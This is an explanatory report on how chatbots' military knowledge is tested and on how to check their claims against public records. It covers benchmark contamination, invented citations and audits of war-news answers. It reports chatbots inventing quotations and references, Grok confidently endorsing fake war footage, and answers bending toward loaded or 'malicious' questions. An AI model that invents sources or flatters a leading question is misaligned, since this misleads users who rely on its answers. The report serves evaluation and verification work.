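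Claude complied with the law at 92 per cent of the points where a legal constraint applied, GPT at 88.5 and Gemini at 85. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied at 31 to 39 per cent. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between refusal and compliance is about 0.85, although the order differs among the three commercial models. These figures don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that a model's refusals are completely unrelated to its compliance. The most likely reason for the correlation is that the large commercial models are both more capable and more cautious, which doesn't make a refusal evidence of legal knowledge.

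GPT-5 had the highest score in SALUTE, with 92 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. It was also used to filter the draft questions, and kept 973 of 8,139. It was supposed to discard questions with a wrong answer key, so it would have tended to remove those where its answer differed from the key, which could have raised its score. It also discarded easy questions, which would have lowered its score.

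The practitioners' audit provides some independent evidence that the questions are sound, though less than its main result suggests. All 400 questions met the standard, but a practitioner could accept a question that failed one of the criteria. Depending on the criterion, 87 to 97 per cent of the practitioners' judgements were favourable.

GPT-5 scored 72 out of 100 on SALUTE's open questions. This score isn't directly comparable with its 92 per cent, because another model marked the open questions for correctness, completeness and relevance. On a sample of 100 questions, that model's marks had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with those of two human evaluators. A good mark doesn't always require military knowledge. One sample question is about the main purpose of preventive maintenance on Army equipment. A reply about fixing small faults before they cause a breakdown got full marks, though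 someone who maintains delivery vans could have written most of it.

### Whether the models had seen the questions

A high score can also mean that the test questions or their answers were in a model's training text, which researchers call contamination. A model that has memorised a fifth of a test and knows 70 per cent of the rest will score 76 per cent rather than 70. That six-point difference is larger than the gap between the first and tenth models on ARMOR 2025.

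Having read the manual behind a question doesn't count as contamination in this sense, since reading manuals is how one learns doctrine. But when a question closely follows the manual's wording, a model may recognise the sentence without being able to apply the rule. The correct answer to one ARMOR 2025 question, on the proportionate use of force, repeats its source almost word for word.

TRAC MilBench has the clearest risk that the models had already seen the questions themselves. Ruiz and Sell took their staff-college questions from online study guides, which contained outdated test questions. Any model trained on web pages could have learned these questions along with their answers, some of which may no longer be correct.

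Ruiz and Sell wanted to keep their datasets private so that nobody could train on them. But testing a commercial chatbot requires sending it the questions, which the company may record. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions or repeating the test. When Park and colleagues looked for existing military tests to use, they found that TRAC MilBench was closed and that another was open only to eligible government or allied personnel. They could not find a public download for WARBENCH.

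The new questions in ARMOR 2025 were based on existing documents: the Pentagon's law of war manual as updated in 2023, a Marine Corps training document from 2020, and a copy of the ethics regulation with amendments up to 2011. Some of the models tested came from the families that drafted the questions, which could have given them an advantage. Johns and colleagues tried to limit this by tying every question to a quoted passage and using equal numbers of questions from each family. They don't report whether models did better on questions from their own family, so some advantage may remain.

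Li and colleagues had a harder problem, because their scenarios come from real wars that many books and web pages describe. They replaced the names of countries, places and weapons with general descriptions. They also gave models the beginning of a scenario to see whether the models would continue it from the historical record, and discarded any scenario that a model recalled. They could run a second, statistical check only on open models, because it required the models' word probabilities.

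The refusals in WARBENCH suggest that this screening was incomplete. All three commercial models refused the scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, and no model refused any from the former Soviet region. Li and colleagues attribute the refusals to the companies' policies on a sensitive current conflict. But the scenarios no longer named the countries, so if that explanation is right, the models must have recognised the conflict anyway, and may also have recalled how the battles went. Something else in those scenarios may have triggered the refusals instead.

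Park and colleagues kept the 1,200 passages behind their test questions out of the training data for their own model, Salute-LLM. They couldn't do this for GPT-5 or the other models, and the same facts may appear in other manuals. Salute-LLM scored 86 per cent on multiple choice, against 77 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size. Some of that difference may come from practice with the style of the questions, because the same Qwen model drafted the test and wrote Salute-LLM's practice questions.

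The War College examination is much less exposed to this problem. A model could have learned good answers to the opening questions, which resemble topics that strategists have debated for decades. But examiners think of the follow-up questions during the examination, so those questions can't be in the model's training text.

### What a pass covers

An oral examination is a good test of whether a chatbot can sustain an argument and how it responds to objections. A few sessions with two or three questions each can't measure how often it gets facts wrong. A written test can measure that for the kind of question it contains. But multiple choice only requires the model to recognise the answer, and none of these written tests shows whether a model would stand by a right answer under pressure.

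Passing a strategy exam is especially weak evidence that a chatbot knows other military subjects, partly because strategy questions let candidates choose much of what they discuss. When the War College examiners let the chatbots choose a regional command to discuss, all four chose the Indo-Pacific, probably because there is so much public material about it. Asked to critique a current US campaign, ChatGPT picked one in Europe that it could discuss in terms of deterrence. By contrast, a question about who has the authority to approve a supply request has one right answer, which may appear in only a few documents.

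The nine core courses on which the examination is based cover subjects such as strategy, leadership, national policy, defence management and regional studies. They don't cover vehicle maintenance, military pay or the details of supply regulations. No examiner asked about these, so the grades don't measure knowledge of them.

Scores can differ widely between subjects within a single test. On SALUTE's multiple-choice questions, Salute-LLM got 98 per cent right on the purpose of exercises or deployments in the news, but 80 per cent right on the steps and structures in doctrine. Only 65 questions were of the first kind, but the gap is too large to be due to luck alone.

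A model's performance also depends on the quality of the information it is given. Claude Opus 4.6, the best candidate at the War College, also had the highest scores for decision quality in WARBENCH, averaging 0.84 out of 1. When Li and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the information in the scenarios with conflicting reports, its score fell to 0.48. The model still had whatever knowledge of strategy had impressed the faculty, but it tended to follow one of the conflicting accounts and ignore the other.

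A chatbot that passes an examination on strategy can still get strategy questions wrong. Gemini passed an examination on joint strategy but gave the wrong name for the joint force's concept. A logistics officer who wants to rely on a chatbot for supply regulations should test it on them and check its answers against the current edition.

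## Checking a chatbot's claims against independent sources

Even a one-sentence answer can contain several claims that need to be checked against different records. Suppose a chatbot writes that ChatGPT has been on GenAI.mil since February 2026 and that 1.7 million personnel have used it there. A reader who looks for one source for the whole sentence will find pages that support parts of it, and may accept the rest without checking it. The procedure below avoids this mistake.

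1. Split the answer into atomic claims, the smallest parts that can be true or false by themselves. The example has three: ChatGPT is on the platform, it has been there since February 2026, and 1.7 million people have used it there.
2. Write down the date that each claim is about. "ChatGPT is on the platform" is about the day of the answer, so an old page can't settle it.
3. Decide which record could settle the claim before searching for anything.
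4. Look the record up on its publisher's own site, without the chatbot's help.
5. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or not checkable, and save a dated copy of the record.

A claim is supported if the record states or directly implies it, and contradicted if the claim and the record can't both be true. It is not checkable if the checker can't access any record that would settle it.

In the example, the department's news service supports the first claim. It contradicts the second, because OpenAI announced in February that ChatGPT would be added to the platform, but it launched there around the start of September. The third can't be checked, because the department's figure of 1.7 million covers the whole platform and its release didn't give one for ChatGPT alone. Press articles can mislead on such points. *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* (Nieberg, 2026) already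 listed ChatGPT among the platform's tools in March. Nieberg may have mistaken the announcement for the launch, or some staff may have had early access, but the department's own record is the better source for the launch date.

The fourth step rules out asking the chatbot whether it was right. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT judge from memory whether the claims in an older model's biographies were true. It accepted 82 per cent of them, whereas human checkers found support in Wikipedia for about 42 per cent. When ChatGPT could read passages from Wikipedia, it accepted 48 per cent. *SAGE* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 rated 81 per cent of its own answers correct from memory, but 64 per cent when it could search. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a model that checks itself from memory still relies on the training that produced the answer.

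Splitting an answer into separate facts can introduce errors too. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four people examine 451 facts that a program had extracted from chatbots' answers. About 13 per cent were incomplete, and half of those were missing a condition. One answer said the price of gold could fall by 20 to 50 per cent or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the program kept only the fall in price. This matters for regulations, which contain many conditions. If a rule lets a unit postpone an inspection while it is deployed, the claim "a unit may postpone the inspection" is false because it leaves out the deployment.

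### Which record can settle a claim

The table lists the main kinds of public record on military matters and where to find each. Most of the examples are American, but many other countries publish similar records.

| Record and where to find it | What it can settle | Limits and the publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and regulations: the Army Publishing Directorate's website | the wording, date and status of an edition | describes what units should do, which may differ from what they do |
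| Treaties: the United Nations Treaty Collection | the text, and which states have joined | doesn't show whether states comply, and states have an interest in claiming that they do |
| Legal manuals: the Pentagon's Law of War Manual | how the department reads the law | other states and lawyers may disagree, and the department has an interest in its own freedom of action |
| Budgets: the Pentagon comptroller's budget pages | what the department asked for | Congress may grant a different sum, and the department is arguing for money |
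| Contracts: the Pentagon's daily contract notices and the USAspending database | the supplier, the purpose and the stated value | the stated value may be a ceiling, and descriptions can be vague |
| Audits: the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress | what auditors found by a certain date | auditors depend partly on records from the body they audit |
| Developers' policies: the company's own dated policy page | what the company permits | doesn't show what customers do, and the company wants to look responsible |
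| Arms and forces data: SIPRI's databases and the IISS *Military Balance* | estimates that one can compare across countries | both institutes receive government money, and the IISS also takes money from arms companies |
| Satellite images: the European Union's Copernicus Browser | what was visible at a place on a date | doesn't show who did something or why, and commercial suppliers may withhold images |

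SIPRI is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and the IISS is the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London.

Someone checking a chatbot's claim can find the right record and still misread it. The Army issued its main operations manual, FM 3-0, in October 2022 and again in March 2025. A chatbot that calls the 2022 edition current is wrong, even if many web pages agree with it. The June 2025 notice of OpenAI's contract listed a value of $200 million, but the Defense Department committed only about $2 million at signing, so the notice doesn't support the claim that the Pentagon paid OpenAI $200 million. SIPRI measures the volume of arms transfers by military capability rather than price, so a chatbot that reports the figure as dollars spent is wrong even if the number matches.

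Claims about policies also need a date. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies in January 2024, so "OpenAI bans military use" was a fair summary of its written policy in 2023 but isn't one now.

A publisher with a stake in the subject can still be the best source on its own actions. The Pentagon is the authority on which chatbots it has put on GenAI.mil, but a weak source on how well they work. Its claim about the benefits of retrieval isn't backed by measurements, so it is only weak evidence that those benefits exist.

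### When two sources are really one

A second source adds confidence only if it got its information independently of the first. Suppose a report has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If two reporters reach the same finding independently, the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent. If ten articles repeat one press release, the chance that all ten are wrong is still 10 per cent, so they count as one source.

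Readers can test whether articles are independent by tracing each one back to where its information came from. Links, identical figures and shared mistakes help them do this. In press coverage of AI in Army doctrine, for example, DefenseScoop based its article on an Army press release that quotes Lt. Col. Scott McMahan, a doctrine writer. Nieberg, who writes for Task & Purpose, interviewed McMahan herself and added useful detail. But both articles depend on one office, the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate, for their account of how carefully doctrine writers check what AI tools produce. The office's director promises that people will review every line, and it would take an auditor or another outsider to confirm that they do. The Army's admission that a tool had used an outdated manual is easier to believe, because the Army gains nothing from inventing it.

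Databases can share a source too. If SIPRI and the IISS give the same figure for a country's military spending, both may have taken it from that country's published budget.

A page written by a chatbot can't confirm a chatbot's claim. Both may repeat the same mistake from the same text, or the page may be a copy of the answer being checked. The AI summary above many search engines' results is also a chatbot's answer. Few pages disclose that a chatbot wrote them, and some websites exist mainly to get propaganda into chatbots' answers. A page that can be shown to date from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is fairly safe. For newer pages, it is best to check the original record.

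### What secrecy does to a check

An empty search is informative only if the search would probably have found something had the claim been true. The Army publishes a list of its unrestricted manuals. If someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a manual exists, and the list would omit a real one only 5 per cent of the time, not finding it there should lower that estimate to about 2 per cent.

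If a programme would be secret, a search of public records will find nothing whether or not it exists. The estimate should therefore stay at 30 per cent after an empty search, and the claim should be recorded as not checkable. An official refusal to comment doesn't change this, because US agencies can lawfully decline to confirm or deny that records exist.

Information about military programmes is often only partly secret. The Government Accountability Office leaves sensitive passages out of the public versions of some reports, and the US defence budget includes classified programmes without describing them. A public record may then support the claim that a programme exists but leave no way to check claims about its purpose. If a chatbot describes that purpose in detail, the detail isn't evidence that the description came from a secret document, since a model can also make up details.

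### References that do not exist

Chatbots often supply references, but the reader still has to check that they exist. McMahan told Nieberg that invented sources are the most common hallucination he and his colleagues see. He gave the example of a 1994 article by a Colonel Jones in *Military Review*, an Army journal. When the staff look for such an article, they find that it doesn't exist.

A reference needs three checks: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is current.

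Reading a reference carefully won't show whether it is real. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes invented references as correctly formatted, appropriate to the context and nearly indistinguishable from real ones. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that the company GPTZero found invented citations that peer reviewers hadn't flagged in 50 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference. GPTZero sells tools for detecting AI-written text, so it has an interest in finding many. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that a public database listed 2,292 court cases involving invented or suspect AI content by November 2026.

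A reader can look for a cited journal article in the journal's own archive or a library catalogue. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that don't exist from references to real papers with wrong details. The reader can correct a wrong author or year and go on to the next check, but if the paper is invented, the claim is left without a source. The 2026 paper also cites a test of 13 models in which between 14 and 95 per cent of citations were hallucinated, depending on the model.

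*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined web addresses cited by ten search-equipped models and research agents. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 per cent of the addresses didn't open. To check whether these pages had ever existed, the researchers searched for them in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted an address as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, 3 to 13 per cent of all addresses were invented. The archive is incomplete, so a missing copy doesn't prove that an address was invented, and it is especially weak evidence for military pages that require a login. When three models could use a tool that tests links, fewer than 1 per cent of the addresses in their final answers were confirmed dead, but the tool couldn't determine whether another 10 to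 20 per cent worked.

A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and used another model to judge the citations. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to relevant pages, but the cited pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims.

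These results may exaggerate the problem. The method applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had none, and it counted a claim as unsupported when the judging model was uncertain. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of trusting a long list of sources. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4, and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

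Models also add claims that are not in the text when summarising a document they are given. *GauntletScore* cites a public ranking of models on this task from October 2026. In that ranking, the latest models from four leading companies, including OpenAI and Google, had hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 per cent.

An old copy of a manual usually does not show that a later edition has replaced it, so checking that a source is current requires the publisher's list of editions.

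### Programs that check claims

Checking every claim by hand is slow and expensive. Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 per biography, because even a short one contained 26 to 41 atomic facts on average. They had asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people and compared each fact with Wikipedia. The share of supported facts in an answer is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

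where A<sub>y</sub> is the list of atomic facts in the answer y, and C is the chosen source, here Wikipedia. The term after the summation sign is 1 for a supported fact and 0 for any other. The system's FActScore is the average of these shares over all the answers it gave, leaving out those it declined to give. ChatGPT scored 58 per cent in 2023. Where two freelancers marked the same answers, they agreed on 88 to 96 per cent of the facts.

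The score is based on the assumptions that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions are reasonable for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but less so for an answer about a war, where official accounts conflict and a single error may matter more than many correct claims.

Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a program retrieves passages from Wikipedia and a language model judges each fact. Its best variants came within two points of the human scores. The error rate for single facts can be higher, because opposite mistakes cancel out in the total. If a program accepts ten false claims and rejects ten true ones out of a hundred, its total is exactly right even though 20 of its verdicts are wrong.

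Google DeepMind's SAFE, from 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits the answer into facts, rewrites each one to make sense by itself, runs several searches and decides whether the results support it. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE matched human raters on 72 per cent of roughly 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker.

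In a later test, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had three people with full internet access check 786 facts from biographies. FActScore did worst, mainly because it looked at only one Wikipedia page. It rejected a true statement about who directed a film because the statement appeared on the film's page, not the actor's. SAFE did better, but the search results it relies on often lack context. Their own method, BAFE, tries Wikipedia first and searches the web only if that fails.

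*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used 621 much harder claims from AI-written research reports. SAFE and similar programs tended to mark a claim as unsupported when they failed to find the right passage. The researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them. The table also includes *Peerify* (2026), which compared automatic and human labels for claims in peer reviews.

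| Program | Claims | Agreement with the human or expert-reviewed label |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE (VentureBeat) | about 16,000 facts from chatbots' answers | 72% |
| FActScore (Zhao and colleagues) | 786 facts from biographies | 70% |
| SAFE (Zhao and colleagues) | the same 786 facts | 84% |
| BAFE (Zhao and colleagues) | the same 786 facts | 89% |
| SAFE (Huang and colleagues) | 621 claims from research reports | 56% |
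| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 (Huang and colleagues) | the same 621 claims | 87% |
| Automatic labels (*Peerify*) | 300 claims from peer reviews | 90% |

On the research reports, SAFE did slightly worse than marking every claim as supported, which would have been right about 60 per cent of the time. It had looked quite good on biographies. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, found similar swings in performance when they tested nine models on four collections of claims. The system that did best on scientific claims scored 0.70 out of 1 on them, but only 0.31 on social-media posts about climate. None of these tests covered military topics, so a user can't assume the figures apply to them.

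The programs' main difficulty was finding the right evidence. When Usmanova and colleagues gave them evidence chosen by people instead, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. Someone who chooses the right manual by hand has therefore already done the part that such programs do worst.

The human labels aren't perfect either. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking tests and found that about 7 per cent were mislabelled and 9 per cent were ambiguous. Correcting or removing these items moved one specialised checker from second place to fifth.

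Even experts can miss many errors when they check claims. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields, and hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8 per cent of these right. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the hidden claims, so the specialists must have missed at least a quarter of the planted errors. The specialists then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three increasingly capable programs, and their accuracy rose to 90.9 per cent. For a military claim, it would be sensible to reach a verdict from the record first, then compare it with a program's evidence, and go back to the record if the two disagree.

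### What a sample of checked claims shows

Nobody can check everything a chatbot might write about a subject, so a tester has to check a sample. Suppose the tester draws 50 claims from a chatbot's answers about Army organisation, compares them with records, and finds 34 supported, 6 contradicted and 10 not checkable. Of the 40 claims the tester could check, 34 were right, or 85 per cent.

Another sample would give a somewhat different result. A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true share in about 95 of 100 such samples. For small samples, the Wilson formula works well:

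$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the share in the sample (0.85), n is the number of checked claims (40), and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval runs from about 71 to 93 per cent. A chatbot that gets 75 per cent of such claims right could easily produce this sample, and so could one that gets 90 per cent right. The tester would need to check roughly 200 claims to narrow the interval to about five points either way.

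The formula assumes that the claims are independent, but claims from one answer aren't. If a chatbot starts from the wrong edition of a manual, several later claims may be wrong for the same reason. In biographies written by GPT-4o, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring facts, and no significant correlation between errors in facts further apart. The correlation between neighbours alone would make 40 claims equivalent to about 33 independent ones.

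But their calculation compares each fact with the average for its own answer, so it leaves out differences between answers, which can be large. In Min and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's score fell from 80 per cent for the best-known people to 16 per cent for the most obscure. Suppose the 40 checked claims came from four answers, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two claims from the same answer. Statisticians would then divide 40 by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, which gives the equivalent of about 21 independent claims and widens the interval to about 65 to 95 per cent. It is better to take one or two claims from each of many answers than ten from each of four.

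The interval also leaves out the ten claims the tester couldn't check. If all ten are true, the chatbot got 44 of the 50 right, or 88 per cent. If all ten are false, it got 68 per cent. Counting them as errors, as FActScore did with facts missing from Wikipedia, could make the chatbot look 20 points worse than it is. Leaving them out without mentioning them would favour a chatbot that makes many claims about secret matters, since nobody could mark those wrong. The tester should publish the numbers of right, wrong and uncheckable claims along with the percentage.

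## What happened when chatbots in use answered questions about wars

Most people who ask a chatbot about a war use a public product with search switched on. Auditors either put a list of questions to the same products and grade the replies, or collect replies that real users have received. Three audits from 2025 deal at least partly with wars. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) produced with the BBC, graded answers to general news questions. Maristany de las Casas's *Talking points* (2025), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, looked for Russian state sources in answers about the war in Ukraine. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined what Grok told users of the social network X in June 2025.

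### How often the answers were wrong

For the EBU study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. Journalists who didn't know which chatbot had written an answer rated it for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any slant the chatbot had added. They called an inaccuracy significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

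They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31 per cent of answers, and Gemini accounted for much of it. Only 20 per cent of the answers had significant inaccuracies, and the rates for the four chatbots were within a few points of one another.

"Why did the US bomb Yemen?" was one of the three questions chatbots answered worst. Even excluding sourcing, 46 per cent of the answers had a significant problem, compared with 16 per cent for "Why does Zelensky not wear suits?" Each question had only about 90 answers, so chance could move the Yemen figure by ten points either way, but it can't explain a gap of 30. The EBU suggests the Yemen question was hard because it involved many actors and an intricate sequence of events. Both questions are about countries at war, so the subject alone is a poor guide to how well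 a chatbot will answer.

The broadcasters have an interest in these results, since they want more control over how AI companies use their content. Their questions also began with a request to use the broadcaster's sources, which few ordinary users would include. The figures are already old, as ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o at the time. The share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's samples had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent in about six months.

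Audits from 2026 reached very different results, largely because they chose their questions differently. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions drawn from BBC reports published the same day. The best chatbots got over 90 per cent of multiple-choice questions right, but their accuracy fell by 11 to 13 per cent when they had to answer freely. The study ended on 22 February, six days before the US and Israel attacked Iran.

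NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on false claims that are already spreading. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated such claims more than 28 per cent of the time in January. In April the company tested the French chatbot Le Chat on ten false claims about the Iran war from Russian, Iranian and Chinese sources, including one that typhus had broken out on a French aircraft carrier. The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation* reports error rates of 50 per cent in English and 56.6 per cent in French. NewsGuard presented each claim in three forms, making 30 questions per language, so the two rates differ by two answers.

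Each round tests so few claims that a single one repeated as true by every chatbot adds ten percentage points to NewsGuard's "fail rate", which also counts replies that decline to answer. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a fail rate of 25 per cent, made up of 20 per cent false answers and 5 per cent non-responses. The rate was 40 per cent in June, which NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) attributes to a surge of breaking news, including the outbreak of the Israel-Iran war. The lower rate in July may therefore be due more to a quieter month than to better chatbots.

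| Audit | Questions and answers | Languages | Who or what graded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, May and June 2025 | 30 questions, 2,709 answers from four chatbots | 14 | 271 journalists | 45% had a significant problem; 20% were significantly inaccurate |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions, 300 answers from four chatbots | 5 | ISD analysts | 18% cited a Russian state-attributed source |
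| DFRLab, June 2025 | users' own questions about one fake video, 312 answers from Grok | mostly English in the wider collection | DFRLab researchers | 31% accepted the video before a correction appeared |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | 2,100 questions to six chatbots | 6 | comparison with same-day BBC reports | best chatbots over 90% right in multiple choice |
| NewsGuard's test of Le Chat (The Decoder), April 2026 | 10 false claims in three forms | 2 | NewsGuard | 50% and 56.6% of answers repeated the claim |

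Each rate applies only to the questions, product versions and dates tested. No audit can give an error rate for military questions in general, because nobody has a list of all the military questions people ask chatbots from which to draw a random sample. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study with more than 3,100 questions, some of them on foreign affairs, but its headline figure of nearly 36 per cent of answers with a factual error applies only to elections. The audits also can't measure systems on classified networks, because outsiders can't put questions to them. Those systems may search different documents and follow different instructions.

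### Checking footage during a war

In wartime many users want to know whether a video is real. Grok answers such questions publicly on X, so DFRLab was able to collect about 450,000 of its posts from 12 to 15 June 2025. A GPT-4.1 model picked out nearly 130,000 about the conflict between Israel and Iran, and about half of those dealt with misinformation or verification. DFRLab didn't grade them all, so the study has no overall error rate.

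It did look closely at replies about one AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which reached 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok 353 times to ask about the video, and it replied 312 times. Before X displayed a community note (a correction written by users), Grok accepted in 31 per cent of its replies that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. In another 3 per cent, it accepted the damage but placed it at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. It also claimed to have read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. A user who asked once had roughly a one-in-three chance of getting a confident mistake, though anyone who asked several times would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

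The airport video was an unusually prominent fake, so the 31 per cent figure isn't typical of Grok's replies. In more than 170 posts, Grok consistently told users that it couldn't verify a viral claim that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli asset living safely in Israel.

Use of Grok rose again when the 2026 war began. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* counted 1.8 million mentions of Grok on the first day, compared with a daily average of 1.27 million. The Irish broadcaster collected examples of errors but didn't calculate an error rate. In one, Grok described a fire at Glasgow's Central Station as missile damage in Tel Aviv. In another, it said a real video of burning drainage canals in Tehran showed a 2017 wildfire in California. Grok didn't correct that answer even after users showed it footage of the 2017 fire and X's head of product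 told it to revise its answer. The War College examiners, by contrast, had found chatbots too ready to change their answers under pressure.

Audits that use only false claims can't detect mistakes like the one about the Tehran video. To measure both kinds of error, an auditor needs to mix genuine footage with the fakes.

Some replies about the Iran war also changed with the phrasing or language of the question, according to *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, by the Persian-language fact-checking group Factnameh. The group considers broad or leading questions about fast-moving events the main danger, because they push the model to fill gaps in what it can verify.

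### What search changes

A chatbot without search can only decline a question about yesterday's air strike or make up an answer. Search often lets it answer correctly, as the results on same-day BBC news show, but a chatbot that can always find a page also has less reason to decline. EBU cites a NewsGuard comparison in which chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of questions in August 2024 and none a year later. In its headline for the comparison, NewsGuard said the rate of false information had nearly doubled.

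Developers had given chatbots access to the web that year and updated them to decline less often, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The changes made chatbots more accurate on some prompts but led them to spread misinformation on others. Because both changes happened in the same year, the comparison can't show how much of the increase came from web access.

The remaining mistakes are of several kinds and need different checks. The simplest occurs when a chatbot copies a page that is wrong. Checking that the source supports the claim won't catch this, so the reader also has to judge the site. A source can also be genuine but old. Copilot drew on a video from 2022 and an article from 2014 to answer "What does NATO do?" ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with a minister's description of Ukraine's minerals deal, although the page it cited named the right person.

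Grok's mistake about a fake video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv is harder to catch. Grok cited reports from CBS News, CNN and Newsweek and concluded that the video seemed real. DFRLab found the reports accurate but incomplete. A user who opened the links would have found good journalism at each one, but reports of strikes on a city don't show that a particular video of the damage is genuine.

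Search doesn't stop a model from inventing quotations. Gemini described Hungary's Viktor Orbán, in quotation marks, as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", but the page it cited doesn't contain the phrase. Of the 1,053 answers in the EBU study that included direct quotations, 12 per cent had significant problems with them.

### Propaganda sites and gaps in coverage

Some publishers may be writing for chatbots on purpose, a practice researchers call "LLM grooming". The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites aimed at audiences in more than 80 countries. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots were repeating false claims from the network, and attributed this to the network's enormous output. Researchers later replied in the Harvard Misinformation Review that chatbots cite such sites mainly in data voids, where reliable pages are scarce. Radina (2025) cites both the NewsGuard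 report and the reply.

The two accounts overlap, because a propagandist can fill a gap deliberately. They differ over what happens when reliable pages also exist. If the cause is volume, the network should appear in answers even on well-covered subjects, and its claims should appear even with search switched off once enough of them have entered the training text. If the cause is gaps, the network should appear mostly in answers about obscure stories, and less often once a reliable page is available.

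The ISD study offers some evidence on well-covered subjects. Maristany de las Casas chose five topics: NATO, peace talks, military recruitment, refugees and war crimes. Each topic had a neutral question, a biased one and a "malicious" one that demanded support for a fixed opinion. On recruitment, the neutral question was whether Ukraine was having trouble finding soldiers, and the malicious one was a request for examples of men being grabbed off the street. ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek all 15 questions in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian.

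Only two links in all 300 answers led to the Pravda network. The network hardly appeared in answers to broad questions about the war, as the data-void account predicts. But ISD, unlike NewsGuard, didn't build its questions around the network's own false stories, and chatbots could still be repeating them. ISD also counted links, so it would have missed any claim that a model had learned in training and repeated without a source.

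Other Russian state-attributed sources were more common, appearing in 11 per cent of the answers to neutral questions, 18 per cent for biased ones and 24 per cent for malicious ones. With 100 answers of each type, the gap between neutral and malicious questions is probably real, but the gap between neutral and biased ones could be due to chance. A chatbot may cite a Russian ministry only to report the ministry's position, so these percentages aren't error rates.

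Data voids could explain the pattern, because a loaded question contains search terms that few reliable pages use, but sycophancy could explain it equally well. Maristany de las Casas also suggests that data voids may explain the differences between topics, since questions about recruitment brought up state sources in nearly a quarter of answers. But he didn't count how many reliable pages each topic had, and Western news organisations have written a lot about Ukrainian recruitment.

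A better test would ask a chatbot the same question before and after a reliable page on the subject appears. The airport video happened to provide such a test. Once the community note was up, Grok cited it 67 times to reject the video, and its accuracy improved, although some replies still accepted the fake. That fits the data-void account, but the Tehran video is a counterexample because Grok disregarded the correction there.

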